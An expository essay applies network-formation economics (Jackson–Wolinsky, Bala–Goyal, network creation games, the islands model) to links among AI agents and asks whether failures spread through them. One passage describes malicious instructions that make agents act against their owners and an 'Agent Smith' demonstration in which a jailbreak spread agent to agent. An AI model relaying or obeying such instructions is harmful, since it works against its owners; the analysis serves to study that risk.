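# Link costs, small-world networks and failure cascades among AI agents

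## Small-world networks and the links between AI agents

In a small-world network, only a few of the possible links exist and a member's neighbours tend to be linked to one another, yet a short chain of links joins almost any two members. The idea goes back to a 1960s experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, in which people in Nebraska tried to get a letter to a stockbroker in Boston by passing it only to acquaintances. The letters that arrived had taken about six steps on average. Researchers later found the same pattern among film actors and in the nervous system of a worm. Economists then tried to explain why anyone would build such a network, using models in which agents pay for the links they keep and choose them for their own benefit. Under some link costs, these choices produce a small-world network.

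AI agents are programs built on language models that call tools, send each other messages and hand over tasks. If these agents, or the companies that run them, pay for their links and choose them selfishly, do they form a small-world network? If they do, does a failure in one agent spread more easily to the rest? The answers depend on what counts as a link, how one measures the network, and what spreads.

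### Measuring a network

A network consists of members, here agents, and the links between pairs of them. A link is any channel by which one agent can affect another. For example, a network might have five agents, A to E. A, B and C are all linked to each other, and C is also linked to D and E, which have no other links. Newman's *The structure and function of complex networks* uses a network of this shape to illustrate clustering, and it can illustrate the other measures too.

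An agent's degree is its number of links. A and B each have degree 2, C has degree 4, and D and E each have degree 1. The path length between two agents is the number of links on the shortest route, so it is 1 from A to C and 2 from A to D. Of the ten pairs of agents, five have a direct link and five are two steps apart, so the mean path length is 1.5. The diameter, the largest path length in the network, is 2.

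The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of an agent are linked to each other, and there are two ways to compute it. The local version calculates this fraction for each agent and averages the results. A has two neighbours, B and C, which are linked, so A scores 1, and so does B. C's four neighbours form six pairs, and only A and B are linked, so C scores 1/6. D and E have one neighbour each, so they have no pairs, and Newman gives them 0. The average is 13/30, or 0.43. The global version pools the pairs from all agents. The network has eight connected triples (an agent together with two of its neighbours), and in three of them the two neighbours are linked, so global clustering is 3/8, or 0.375.

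Even the local figure depends on how one scores agents with fewer than two neighbours. Jackson (2005), in *The Economics of Social Networks*, notes that one could score them as 1, but thinks it more sensible to leave them out. For the five agents above, the first choice would raise local clustering to 0.83 and the second to 0.72, with the same links in both cases.

The gap between local and global clustering becomes extreme when there are hubs, which are agents or services with far more links than most. Suppose that two hubs are linked to each other and that each of a hundred other agents is linked only to both hubs. By the formulas in *Economic Small-World Behavior in Weighted Networks*, local clustering is then 0.98 and global clustering 0.03. Local clustering is high because it averages the agents' scores, and every ordinary agent scores 1, since its only two neighbours are linked. Global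 clustering is low because it pools all pairs of neighbours, and most of these belong to the hubs, which have 5,050 pairs each, nearly all unlinked. Real networks show a milder version of this gap. Newman lists an early map of the Internet with local clustering of 0.39 and global clustering of 0.035. AI agents could plausibly form a similar network, with two popular services and a hundred customers, so whether an agent network counts as "highly clustered" can depend heavily on the measure used.

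### The Watts–Strogatz construction

Whether clustering is high also depends on the comparison, which is usually with a random network that has the same number of agents and links. In that network, two neighbours of an agent are no more likely to be linked than any other two agents, so clustering equals the mean degree divided by the number of agents. Paths are still short, because the number of agents within reach multiplies with each step. If each agent has ten neighbours, about a hundred agents are two steps away from any given agent and about a thousand are three steps away. The distance needed to reach everyone therefore grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

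In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published a construction that moves gradually from an orderly network to a random one. It starts with agents on a ring, say 1,000 of them, each with links to its ten nearest neighbours, five on either side. That makes 5,000 links. With z for the degree, clustering on such a ring is

C = 3(z − 2) / 4(z − 1),

which for z = 10 gives 24/36, or about 0.67. Paths are long. One step covers at most five places and the opposite side of the ring is 500 places away, so the longest trip takes 100 steps and the average one about 50.

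The next step is to go through the links one at a time and, with probability p, move one end of the link to an agent picked at random. A moved link will usually join two distant parts of the ring, which makes it a shortcut. The path lengths below come from simulations by Watts and Strogatz, as reported in Newman's *Models of the Small World*. The clustering values for the two partly rewired rings come from a formula in Barrat and Weigt's *On the properties of small-world network models*.

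| Network of 1,000 agents, mean degree 10 | Links moved (about) | Mean path length | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Ring with 1 link in 64 rewired | 78 | 7.4 | 0.64 |
| Ring with 1 link in 4 rewired | 1,250 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Random network | – | 3.2 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the small world, moving 78 of the 5,000 links cuts the mean path length from 50 to 7.4 and barely changes clustering. By Barrat and Weigt's formula, clustering falls roughly as (1 − p)³, because a triangle survives only if all three of its links stay where they were. Path length falls much faster because a shortcut shortens the path between the two agents at its ends, between their neighbours, and between the neighbours of those neighbours. On a large ring with few shortcuts, the proportion by which paths shrink depends on the number of shortcuts, not on their share of all links. Newman estimates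 that about five and a half shortcuts halve the mean path length and 56 cut it to a tenth.

An agent that inspected only its own neighbourhood would find almost the same density of links before and after the rewiring, and so would an engineer who can see only one company's part of a larger network. Seeing the change from a large world to a small one requires a map of the whole network.

The construction needs a large, sparse network, with a typical degree far below the number of agents but comfortably above the logarithm of that number. Most small teams, including any team of five agents, cannot meet this condition. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (2025) proposes small-world wiring for debates between language models and reports that the common designs today are the ring and the fully connected team. A fully connected team has path length 1 and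 clustering 1, but it is not a small world in any useful sense because every possible link exists.

The construction also gives every member roughly the same number of links. Newman points out that this fits most real networks badly, because they tend to have a few members with very many links. These hubs shorten paths by themselves. If 999 agents each have a single link, to the same central service, no two of them are more than two steps apart, yet clustering is zero. Short paths among AI agents are therefore weak evidence of a small world unless clustering has also been measured and both have been compared with a suitable random network.

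Finally, the nodes in the construction don't choose their links. Jackson and Rogers (2004), in *The Economics of Small Worlds*, call such models "mechanical" because they specify how links form but not why anyone would form them that way. An economic model has to derive the shortcuts from each agent's costs and benefits.

### How AI agents are linked

The most common kind of link is probably the tool call, in which an agent asks software to fetch data or carry out an action. Many tool calls now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Under the MCP specification (2026), a client working on the agent's behalf can ask a server what it offers and then send it requests, which the server answers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million a month, four times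 as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of links, but they show how widely developers have adopted the standard.

Agents can also call an API directly. An API is an interface through which one program requests data or services from another, and many tools are APIs that agents reach through an MCP server. An agent often reaches its language model through an API too. Two agents that have never exchanged a message may therefore depend on the same model provider, which a map showing only messages would omit.

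Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is a separate standard for direct messages between agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it without a person arranging the handover. The first stable version came out in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard. It also explains that MCP connects an agent to internal tools and data, while A2A connects agents across organisational boundaries. If agents inside a company are already densely linked, an A2A connection to another company is the obvious candidate for a shortcut.

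Some agents affect each other without exchanging messages, because one writes to a file, a database or a shared workspace and another reads it later. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people and agents working together in this way. Shared stores are awkward to represent in a network because the clustering depends on how the analyst draws them. If six agents use one store, the analyst can link every pair of agents, which gives a clustering of 1, or draw the store as a seventh node linked to each agent, which gives a clustering of 0. The film-actor network has the same problem. Every film links all its cast members to each other, which produces many triangles regardless of how actors choose their work.

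Many teams also have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a job and assigns the parts. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, where a lead agent delegates to several teammates that coordinate while working in parallel. When teammates report only to the lead, the network is a star with no clustering. Adding a link between two teammates forms a triangle with the lead, so a few of these links raise clustering quickly.

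Any of these links may run one way. Network researchers call such links directed and count incoming and outgoing links separately. Failures spread in the direction of influence, which can differ from the direction of the request. For example, when an agent requests a price, the answer affects the agent, but the request doesn't affect the price service. If the agent can also place orders, influence runs both ways.

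Suppose that, among the five agents from earlier, D and E receive work from C and send nothing back. An error that begins with A can still reach the other four in at most two steps, but an error that begins with D can reach none of the others. The undirected measures stay the same. Jackson notes that an analyst may treat directed links as if they ran both ways or follow their direction. A study of how failures spread has to follow the direction, or it will count routes that no failure can take.

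### What passes along a link

A false claim spreads when one agent states it and another accepts it and builds on it, even if no one intends harm. Two models of this process separate the network's links from the agents' behaviour. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses one parameter for how readily an agent adopts an error and a separate term for the agent's exposure through the network. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses one matrix to record which agent receives whose output and another to record how each agent's processing changes an error in its input. Applying their product to the current errors gives the errors one step later.

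A malicious instruction is text or an image that an attacker has created to make an agent act against its owner's wishes. Some of these instructions also make the agent pass them on. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) distinguishes such attacks from ordinary error propagation and cites an earlier demonstration called Agent Smith, in which a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) spread from agent to agent as they met in random pairs. An attacker can choose which agent to target first and revise the input until it works, so average figures for accidental errors are a poor guide to the danger from attacks.

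In a loss of service, a tool, model or agent stops responding, and the agents that depend on it cannot finish their work. The failure spreads from the provider to its dependents without any agent having to believe something false, and a second provider can stop it immediately. Extra links are therefore useful against a loss of service, but may be less useful against the other failures. Another source of messages might correct a false claim or introduce a new one, and it adds a route by which a malicious instruction can arrive.

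Because these failures spread along different links and in different directions, one group of agents can have several networks at once. The messages among the agents might form a small world, in which a false claim can reach any agent in a few steps, while their dependence on a single model provider forms a star, in which an outage reaches every agent in one step.

A link between two agents also doesn't guarantee that anything passes along it. *ValueFlow* (2026) measured how far a change planted in the values of one language-model agent shifted the output of the whole system. It then tried to predict the shift from each agent's own susceptibility and two facts about the network: how much of it the altered agent could reach, and how many incoming links diluted the influence. Over 144 combinations of value, network and position, the prediction explained about 12% of the variation. It worked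 fairly well when the agents formed a mesh (a correlation of 0.67) or a chain (0.52). In the star, where one central agent combined what the others sent, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.23.

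## What selfish agents build when every link costs the same

Most economic work on this question builds on the connections model, which Jackson and Wolinsky introduced in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (1996). In this game, each agent benefits from every agent it can reach, directly or through others, and bears a cost for each direct link. When all links cost the same, the best network for the group is usually a star, in which every link runs to a single hub. A star has no clustering, so it isn't a small-world network. Later models changed who bears the cost of a link, who must agree to it and what agents want, but most also lead to stars, rings or trees.

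### The connections model

A directly linked agent is worth δ, a number between 0 and 1. An agent two steps away is worth δ², one three steps away δ³, and so on, much as news loses value each time someone passes it on. An agent out of reach is worth nothing. Each link costs c to each of the two agents it joins. Agent i therefore earns

uᵢ = Σ δ^t(i,j) − c·kᵢ,

where the sum runs over all other agents j, t(i,j) is the path length between i and j, and kᵢ is the degree of i.

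Two agents can add a link only if both agree, but either can cut it alone. A network is pairwise stable if no agent gains by cutting a link and no two agents would both agree to add one. Jackson and Wolinsky call this a relatively weak requirement. It covers only changes to one link at a time, not rearrangements by larger groups. A network is efficient if no other network has a higher total payoff, even if some of its agents do badly.

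Two agents that share a neighbour but have no link to each other are each worth δ² to the other, and a direct link would raise this to δ. If c is below the difference, δ − δ², they will add the link, and agents further apart have even more to gain. Every agent then links to every other, and this complete network is efficient and the only stable one.

If c is between δ − δ² and δ + (N − 2)δ²/2, the efficient network is a star. A star connects all N agents with N − 1 links, the fewest possible, and leaves every unlinked pair two steps apart, which is as close as unlinked agents can be. Any further link would cost the two agents it joins more than they gained from it. At the upper limit, the star's total payoff falls to zero, and above it the efficient network has no links.

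A star is stable only if the centre is also willing to keep its links. An agent at the edge of the star, or spoke, reaches everyone through one link, at cost c. The centre bears the same cost for that link but reaches only the spoke, which is worth δ. When c is above δ, the centre does better by cutting its links, even though the star is still efficient.

| Link cost | With 10 agents and δ = 0.8 | Efficient network | Pairwise stable networks |
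|---|---|---|---|
| Below δ − δ² | Below 0.16 | Complete | Complete only |
| From δ − δ² to δ | 0.16 to 0.8 | Star | Star, and others if N is at least 4 |
| From δ to δ + (N − 2)δ²/2 | 0.8 to 3.36 | Star | Empty, and sometimes others, but never the star |
| Above δ + (N − 2)δ²/2 | Above 3.36 | Empty | Empty; any other is inefficient |

A stable network also never splits into separate groups of linked agents. If A finds its link to B worth keeping, an agent from another group would value a link to B even more, because it would gain access to A as well. B would value that link for the same reason, so the two groups would join.

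### An example with ten agents

With ten agents, δ = 0.8 and c = 0.5, the centre of a star earns 0.3 on each of its nine links, or 2.7. Each spoke earns 0.3 on its own link and 0.64 from each of the eight other spokes, or 5.42. The total is 51.48. In the complete network, each agent earns 2.7 and the total is 27, because the agents maintain 45 links instead of nine. The star is also stable, because the centre would lose 0.3 by cutting a link, and two spokes that linked to each other would each gain 0.16 in benefit but incur a link cost of 0.5.

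If c rises to 1, each spoke still earns 4.92 and the star's total is 42.48, the highest possible. But the centre loses 0.2 on every link, or 1.8 in total, so it cuts them. Each spoke could pay the centre slightly more than 0.2 to keep the link and still have about 4.7 left, but this version of the model has no such payments. Jackson and Wolinsky show that the conflict between stability and efficiency is general. Guaranteeing that some efficient network is stable requires giving part of the total to agents that contribute nothing to it.

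The agents may end up with no links, since a single link between two isolated agents would leave each of them 0.2 worse off. A ring is also stable at this cost. Each agent in it earns 3.05 and would earn only 2.46 after cutting one of its two links, because the others would then be up to nine steps away. Adding a link across the ring would bring the agent at each end at most 0.93, less than the link's cost. The ring's total payoff is 30.5, well below the star's, even though the ring has one more link. Jackson and Wolinsky give another example with 16 agents, δ = 0.9 and c = 1, arranged as a tetrahedron with one agent at each corner and two more along each edge. This network uses 18 links where a star would use 15, and its total payoff is about 140 where the star's would be 167.

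Of these networks, only the complete one contains triangles. A cost high enough to stop agents from linking to everyone also stops them from closing a triangle just to be one step nearer to each other. Triangles survive only when their links also serve as routes to other agents. Suppose three hubs are linked to each other and have three spokes each. With δ = 0.8 and c = 0.5, a link between two hubs is worth 0.544 to each, of which 0.384 comes from being closer to the other hub's spokes. This is more than the link's cost, so the hubs keep their links, and the network is pairwise stable. However, its global clustering is only 0.1, compared with about 0.17 for a random network with as many agents and links.

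Costly links keep paths short. Jackson and Wolinsky also consider agents that gain only from others within D steps, and prove that any two agents in a stable connected group are then at most 2D − 1 steps apart. But a small world also needs dense neighbourhoods, and agents have little reason to form them unless links cost less among some agents than among others.

### When one side pays

In the connections model, both agents must agree to a link and both pay for it. In Bala and Goyal's *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (2000), an agent can link to anyone without their consent, but it pays the full cost. In the one-way version of the game, only the agent that pays receives anything through the link, as when someone subscribes to a newsletter. In the two-way version, both agents benefit, as in a phone call that one person pays for. In the simplest case, distance doesn't matter, and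 every agent within reach is worth the same amount, b.

Since agents don't need consent to form links, the natural test of stability is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing its own links while the others keep theirs. Too many networks pass this test. *It's all about Connections* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2003) reports that the one-way game with low link costs has 58 such networks for four agents and more than 20,000 for six. Bala and Goyal therefore focus on strict equilibria, in which any agent that changed its own links would be worse off.

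In the one-way game, the only strict equilibrium with any links is a wheel, a ring in which each agent pays for one link to the next. Each agent reaches all the others through its one link and would lose access to at least one of them if it dropped or moved that link. The wheel is the only strict equilibrium if a link costs less than b. If a link costs more than b but less than (N − 1)b, the empty network is also a strict equilibrium.

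The two-way game leads to a star in which the centre pays for every link. Suppose A pays for a link to B, and B is also linked to C. A could link to C instead and still reach B through it, for the same payoff, so the equilibrium isn't strict. In a strict equilibrium, an agent that someone else pays to link to must therefore have no other links, and only a star paid for by its centre meets this condition. The star requires links that cost less than b, because each one connects the centre to only one more agent. If links cost more, the only strict equilibrium is the empty network.

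Neither network is a small world. The wheel lacks short paths, and in a wheel of 50 agents information travels 25 steps on average. Charging for distance doesn't add triangles. In *Formation of Circular Directed Networks with Shared Link Costs* (2026), Larrosa and Tohmé make an agent pay a fee for every link along the routes it uses, and strict equilibria are again wheels. When they let information flow both ways in *Optimal Networks with Accumulative Costs and Bidirectional Communication* (2026), they get a line.

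The assumptions affect who pays for the links more than they affect the shape of the network. Hojman and Szeidl (2008), in *Core and periphery in networks*, assume that benefits fade with distance and that each additional connection is worth less than the one before. The only equilibrium in their model is also a star, but the agents at the edge pay for all the links and the centre earns the most. In an extension where agents can bargain over links and pay each other for them, the network is still a star, provided that the gains from connections grow with the size of agents' neighbourhoods.

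Stars can appear even when agents don't care about reaching anyone. In the model in *Bridging Network Gaps Under Limited Perception* (Cabau and Tenev, 2026), agents gain only from being the sole go-between for others. Stars are pairwise stable, and so are stars with some links between spokes, as long as no loop runs through all the spokes. These extra links create triangles, but links in this model are free.

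### When agents want to be close to everyone

Computer scientists have mostly studied the network creation game, which Fabrikant and colleagues proposed in 2003. An agent buys links at a price of α each, without consent, and both sides can use them. It also pays one unit for every step between itself and each other agent, so its total cost is

α × (number of links bought) + (sum of path lengths to all other agents).

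In this game, distant agents matter as much as near ones, because an extra step of distance adds the same cost whether it is the second step or the eleventh. For α above 2, the network with the lowest total cost is again a star. Adding a link between two spokes would cost α and reduce total distance by only two units, one for each spoke.

Selfish agents may settle on a network that costs more than the cheapest one. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the cheapest network. *The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games* (Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2012) shows that short paths limit this ratio. If some agent in an equilibrium network is within d steps of all the others, the network costs at most d + 1 times as much as the star.

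Their argument for cheap links shows why selfish agents stay close together. In a network of n agents, more than n/(2α) must be within two steps of any agent u. Otherwise, some agent two steps away would lie on u's shortest paths to more than α others, and u would buy a link to it. If another agent v is six or more steps from u, a link to u would bring v at least one step closer to everyone within two steps of u. Since v hasn't bought that link, there can be at most α such agents. Both conditions can hold only if α is at least √(n/2). With 1,000 agents and a link price α below 22, therefore, no two agents are more than five steps apart, and the network costs at most six times as much as a star.

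When links are expensive, equilibrium networks are trees, which have no loops and so no clustering. *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture* (Dippel and Vetta, 2023) proves this for n agents whenever the link price α is above 2n, and the conjecture is that α above n is enough. Fabrikant and colleagues had already shown that an equilibrium tree costs at most five times as much as the star. Triangles are ruled out at a lower price. An agent that drops one side of a triangle can go round the other two, which puts it at most one step further from anyone, so it will drop the link if α is greater than the number of other agents. Below that price a triangle can last, but only if each link in it shortens the buyer's path to at least α agents.

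Link prices close to n are the least understood. At these prices, a link costs an agent about as much as a one-step increase in its average distance from the others. Demaine and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy stays below a fixed limit when α is below n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above 0. *On the Constant Price of Anarchy Conjecture* (Àlvarez and Messegué, 2018) proves the same for α above (1 + ε)n. Between these ranges, the best known upper bound is 2^O(√log n), which grows more slowly than any power of n, but no one has shown that the price of anarchy itself grows with n.

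In a related game, an agent cares only about the distance to the agent furthest from it. For this game, Schlegel (2026), in *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game*, describes a family of equilibrium networks whose cost relative to the star has no upper limit. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the construction and the proof. The ratio grows extremely slowly with the number of agents. The smallest network in the family has 59,280 agents, each eight steps from the agent furthest from it, and costs more than 2.6 times as much as the star. The next has about 120 million agents and a ratio above 5.3. Schlegel notes that the construction doesn't carry over to the original game, where it is still unknown whether the ratio has an upper limit.

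Selfish choices can do much more damage when both agents must agree to a link and both pay for it. Demaine and colleagues show that the worst pairwise stable network then costs on the order of √α times as much as the star, for α up to n. The ratio falls again at higher link prices. As with the ten agents at c = 1, an agent may have a lot to gain from a link that the other agent has no reason to pay for.

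### Laboratory tests with people

Falk and Kosfeld tested Bala and Goyal's game on 160 students in Zurich, who played in groups of four. Each group played five rounds, and each student played in three groups, which produced 600 networks. Players earned 10 points for everyone they could reach, including themselves. A link cost 5, 15 or 25 points in the one-way game and 5 or 15 in the two-way game.

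The one-way predictions did well. Between 41% and 59% of networks were strict equilibria, depending on the cost, and nearly all of these were wheels. As the players learned, the share of networks in equilibrium, strict or not, rose from 13% in the first round to 83% in the last.

In the two-way game, no group formed the star that theory predicts for cheap links, in which the centre pays for every link. Even ordinary equilibria made up only 31% of networks at a cost of 5, and 9% at a cost of 15. Deciding who should be the centre may have been part of the difficulty, but it doesn't explain why groups that reached an equilibrium, and so had already solved that problem, usually left it in the next round. Falk and Kosfeld think unfairness played an important part. At a cost of 5, the centre of the star would earn 25 points and everyone else 40. Players were less likely to keep their links the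 more unequal the payoffs were.

*In Search of Stars* (Ule, Goeree and Riedl, 2007) also found no stars in an experiment where all players were alike and benefits faded with distance. Predictions held up better in a six-player game where both players had to agree to a link. *The Strategic Formation of Networks* (Carrillo and Gaduh) found that play in this game tended to settle on a pairwise stable network if one existed and didn't settle otherwise. If several existed, players tended to choose one with high payoffs.

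Experiments with four or six people reveal little about large networks, so Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2019), in *Network Formation in Large Groups*, built a platform where many people can add and drop links in continuous time while watching the network change on screen. In *Large Scale Experiments on Networks*, they used it for three games with groups of 8 to 100 people. The networks were sparse and almost always highly efficient, with dominant hubs in some games and evenly spread links in others.

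Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on Group Size Effects in Network Formation Games*, then compared groups of 10 and 50 in Bala and Goyal's game, with 240 people in each version. Each round lasted six minutes, the first of which was practice. Reaching another person was worth up to 10 points. Each step of distance reduced this benefit by a tenth in the two-way game but had no effect in the one-way game. A link cost 20 points in the small groups and 100 in the large ones, so it was worth forming only if it led to many people. The table shows averages for the last 30 seconds of the rounds, with efficiency as a share of the highest possible total payoff.

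| Game | Group size | Predicted network | Efficiency | Links paid for per person | Mean path length (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 10 | Wheel | 91% | 1.07 | 4.2 (5) |
| One-way | 50 | Wheel | 37% | 1.21 | 6.6 (25) |
| Two-way | 10 | Star | 88% | 0.91 | 2.0 (1.8) |
| Two-way | 50 | Star | 81% | 1.11 | 2.8 (1.96) |

The wheel broke down in the large groups, even though people bought enough links to form one. On average, the largest part of the network in which everyone could reach everyone else held only about half the group. The path length of 6.6 refers to that part alone, so it doesn't show that the whole network was well connected. In a wheel, a single missing link stops most people from reaching everyone. Choi and colleagues estimate that people in these groups linked to whoever had the most links about 20% of the time, even though this was generally not their best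 choice.

Large groups came much closer to a star, in contrast to Falk and Kosfeld's results, but the games differ in an important way. At these costs, the spokes buy the links in the predicted star, so the centre of a 50-person star earns 451 points and each spoke earns 308. Some people competed to be the centre by buying many links early on and dropping them once others had linked to them. But the best-connected person in a large group averaged about −60 points, while someone with no links would have earned 10.

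Choi and colleagues call the two-way networks "small world" because they are sparse and have short paths, but a star has both properties too. Whether the networks were also clustered depends on where the few links beyond those of a star went. At 1.11 links per person, a group of 50 has about 55 links, six more than a star needs. If each of those six joined a separate pair of spokes, local clustering would be 0.24 and global clustering 0.015. Clustering in a random network with as many links would be about 0.04, so the answer would again depend on the measure, with local clustering above the random level and global clustering below it.

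## How uneven link costs produce a small world

Agents form dense neighbourhoods when links cost less among some of them than among others. Jackson and Rogers showed this with the islands model, a version of the connections model with K islands of J agents each. A link costs each of its two agents c if they are on the same island and a higher amount, C, if they are not. A link between islands is called a bridge. An island can represent a place, a shared research interest or a political camp. As before, an agent t steps away is worth δ^t, but agents more than D steps away are worth nothing.

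### Cheap local links and valuable bridges

Jackson and Rogers's main result, Proposition 1, has two conditions:

c < δ − δ² and C < δ + (J − 1)δ².

If both conditions hold, then in every pairwise stable network and every efficient one, all J agents on each island link to each other, and the network's diameter is at most D + 1. If C is also above δ − δ³, the local and global clustering coefficients are both at least (J − 1)(J − 2)/(J²K²).

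The islands are complete for the same reason that all agents link to each other when every link costs less than δ − δ². If two agents on the same island were not linked, each would gain more than c by adding the link. The link would make nobody else worse off, so an efficient network must include it too.

The diameter is limited because agents on distant islands gain from building a bridge. If i and j are on different islands and at least D + 2 steps apart, everyone else on j's island is one step from j and so at least D + 1 steps from i. i therefore gets no benefit from anyone on that island. A link to j would give i a benefit of δ from j and δ² from each of j's J − 1 neighbours. By the second condition, this total is more than C, and j would gain just as much from i's island, so the two would build the bridge. Agents will accept the high cost of a distant link because it connects them to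 a whole island.

For the clustering bound, take an agent with L bridges. Its J − 1 local neighbours all link to each other. In the worst case no other pair of its neighbours does, which leaves it with a clustering of

(J − 1)(J − 2) / [(J + L − 1)(J + L − 2)].

An agent can have at most J(K − 1) bridges, one to each agent on the other islands. Substituting this number for L and rounding down gives the bound in the proposition.

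### Two islands of five agents

Jackson and Rogers give no numerical example, so this one uses two islands of five agents, with δ = 0.8, c = 0.1 and C = 1. A local link is worth at least 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16 to each agent and costs 0.1, so every agent links to all the others on its island. If no link joins the two islands, each agent earns 0.7 from each of its four links, or 2.8 in total.

The first bridge gives each of the two agents that build it a benefit of 0.8 + 4 × 0.64 = 3.36, at a cost of 1. It also puts every agent within three steps of every other. If two other agents built a second bridge, the distance between them would fall from three steps to one, a gain of 0.288 for each of them. Each would also be two steps instead of three from three other agents, a gain of 0.128 per agent. Each builder's total gain would be 0.672, less than the cost of 1. Other positions for the second bridge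 are no better, so a stable network has exactly one bridge.

This network has a diameter of 3 and a mean path length of 1.89. The eight agents without a bridge each have a clustering of 1 and the two with a bridge each have 0.6, so local clustering averages 0.92. Global clustering is 0.88. A random network with the same number of agents and links would have a clustering of 0.42. The example shows how the model works, but with only ten agents and 21 of the 45 possible links, the network is too small and dense to be a real small world.

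The agents that build the bridge end up with 5.16 each, while the others get 5.49 without bearing any of its link cost. Every agent would prefer that others build it, but any two agents on separate islands would still rather build it themselves than have no bridge.

The number of bridges depends on their cost. When L bridges exist and no agent has more than one, two agents without a bridge each gain δ − δ³ + (J − L − 1)(δ² − δ³) by building another. This formula gives the stable numbers in the table below. The efficient numbers follow from Jackson and Rogers's Proposition 2, which also includes the gains to the builders' neighbours.

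| Cost of a bridge to each builder (C) | Bridges in a stable network | Bridges in an efficient network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.16 | 25 (all possible) | 25 |
| 0.16 to 0.29 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.29 to 0.42 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.42 to 0.54 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.54 to 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.67 to 0.80 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.80 to 1.06 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.06 to 3.36 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.36 to 14.11 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 14.11 | 0 | 0 |

Selfish agents often build too few bridges here, and never too many. At C = 1 the loss is tiny, because a second bridge would raise the total payoff only from 54.22 to 54.34. The loss is large at C = 5, where a bridge would cost its two builders 5 each and bring the ten agents a total benefit of 28.2. No two agents would build it, because each would receive only 3.36 of that benefit.

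### How much the proposition guarantees

The published clustering bound is too low to establish a small world. It is roughly 1/K², while a random network with the same number of links has clustering of at least (J − 1)/(JK), or roughly 1/K, because every agent has at least J − 1 links. The bound is therefore always below the random level. For the two islands of five, it is 0.12, against a random level of 0.42 and an actual value of 0.92. Jackson and Rogers's point that clustering in a random network falls to zero as the population grows holds only if agents' degrees don't grow with it. If the number of islands stays the same and the islands get larger, degrees grow too, and the random level stays near 1/K or above it.

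The formula for an agent with L bridges is much more informative when L is the agent's actual number of bridges. An agent with one bridge on an island of five has a clustering of at least 0.6. Whether the whole network is highly clustered then depends on how many agents have many bridges, which the proposition does not specify.

The limit of D + 1 on the diameter has a different weakness. It depends on agents getting nothing from anyone more than D steps away. Without such a cut-off, D has to be at least as large as the longest possible path, so the limit rules out nothing.

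A similar argument gives a limit that doesn't need the cut-off. Suppose that i and j are on different islands and d steps apart. A link would raise what j is worth to i from δ^d to δ. Each of j's J − 1 neighbours is at least d − 1 steps from i and would now be at most two steps away. So i gains at least

δ − δ^d + (J − 1)(δ² − δ^(d−1)),

and j gains at least as much. If this is more than C, the pair will link, so no two agents in a stable network can be d steps apart. With islands of five, δ = 0.8 and C = 1, the expression is 0.90 for d = 4 and 1.39 for d = 5. The diameter can therefore be at most 4, however many islands there are. More generally, the expression approaches δ + (J − 1)δ² as d grows, so a limit that doesn't depend on the number of islands exists whenever Proposition 1's condition on C holds.

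A larger example shows that the model can produce a sparse small world. With 20 islands of five agents and C raised to 1.5, one agent can act as a hub, with a bridge to a single agent on each of the other 19 islands. The hub keeps each bridge because it brings 3.36, and its partners gain even more. The most valuable missing link would join two agents without bridges on different outer islands, which are four steps apart. It would bring each of them 1.21, less than its cost, so the network is stable. At C = 1 they would build that link, so this network would not be stable.

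The 100 agents have 219 of the 4,950 possible links. The mean path length is 3.4, close to the roughly 3.1 expected in a random network of the same size and degree. Local clustering is 0.91 and global clustering is 0.65, compared with 0.04 in a random network. The published bound is 0.0012. Local and global clustering differ mainly because of the hub, whose 23 neighbours form 253 pairs, of which only six are linked.

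### Where the small world disappears

Triangles depend on local links having a low cost, as in the basic connections model. If the local link cost c for the two islands of five rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which is above δ − δ², a stable network is a star on each island with a bridge between the two centres. Its mean path length is 2.16, only slightly longer than before, but it has no triangles, so its clustering is zero.

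Jackson and Rogers note that triangles can still occur at such costs, though they usually don't, and that the network is still clustered in a looser sense. In the pair of stars, agents have 8 of the 20 possible local links but only 1 of the 25 possible bridges. The usual clustering coefficients don't measure this difference because they count only triangles.

Slow decay has the same effect as expensive local links. When δ is close to 1, an agent two steps away is worth almost as much as a neighbour, so a direct link adds little. At δ = 0.99, for example, local links must cost less than 0.01 for the islands to be complete. Fast decay is also a problem, because then neither a neighbour nor the island behind it is worth much. The gap δ − δ² peaks at 0.25, when δ = 0.5. If local links cost more than 0.25, no value of δ guarantees complete islands.

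With two islands of five, c = 0.1 and C = 1, the stable network is two complete islands joined by one bridge when δ is between about 0.39 and 0.89. Just below this range, the islands are still complete, but nobody builds the bridge. Above it, the bridge is still worth building, but the islands start to lose their triangles.

*Network formation with heterogeneous players* (Galeotti, Goyal and Kamphorst, 2006) studies groups with low-cost internal links in a version of Bala and Goyal's two-way game. In the extreme case where the value of a connection doesn't decay with distance, an agent gains nothing from a second route to someone it already reaches, so equilibrium networks have no loops and hence no triangles.

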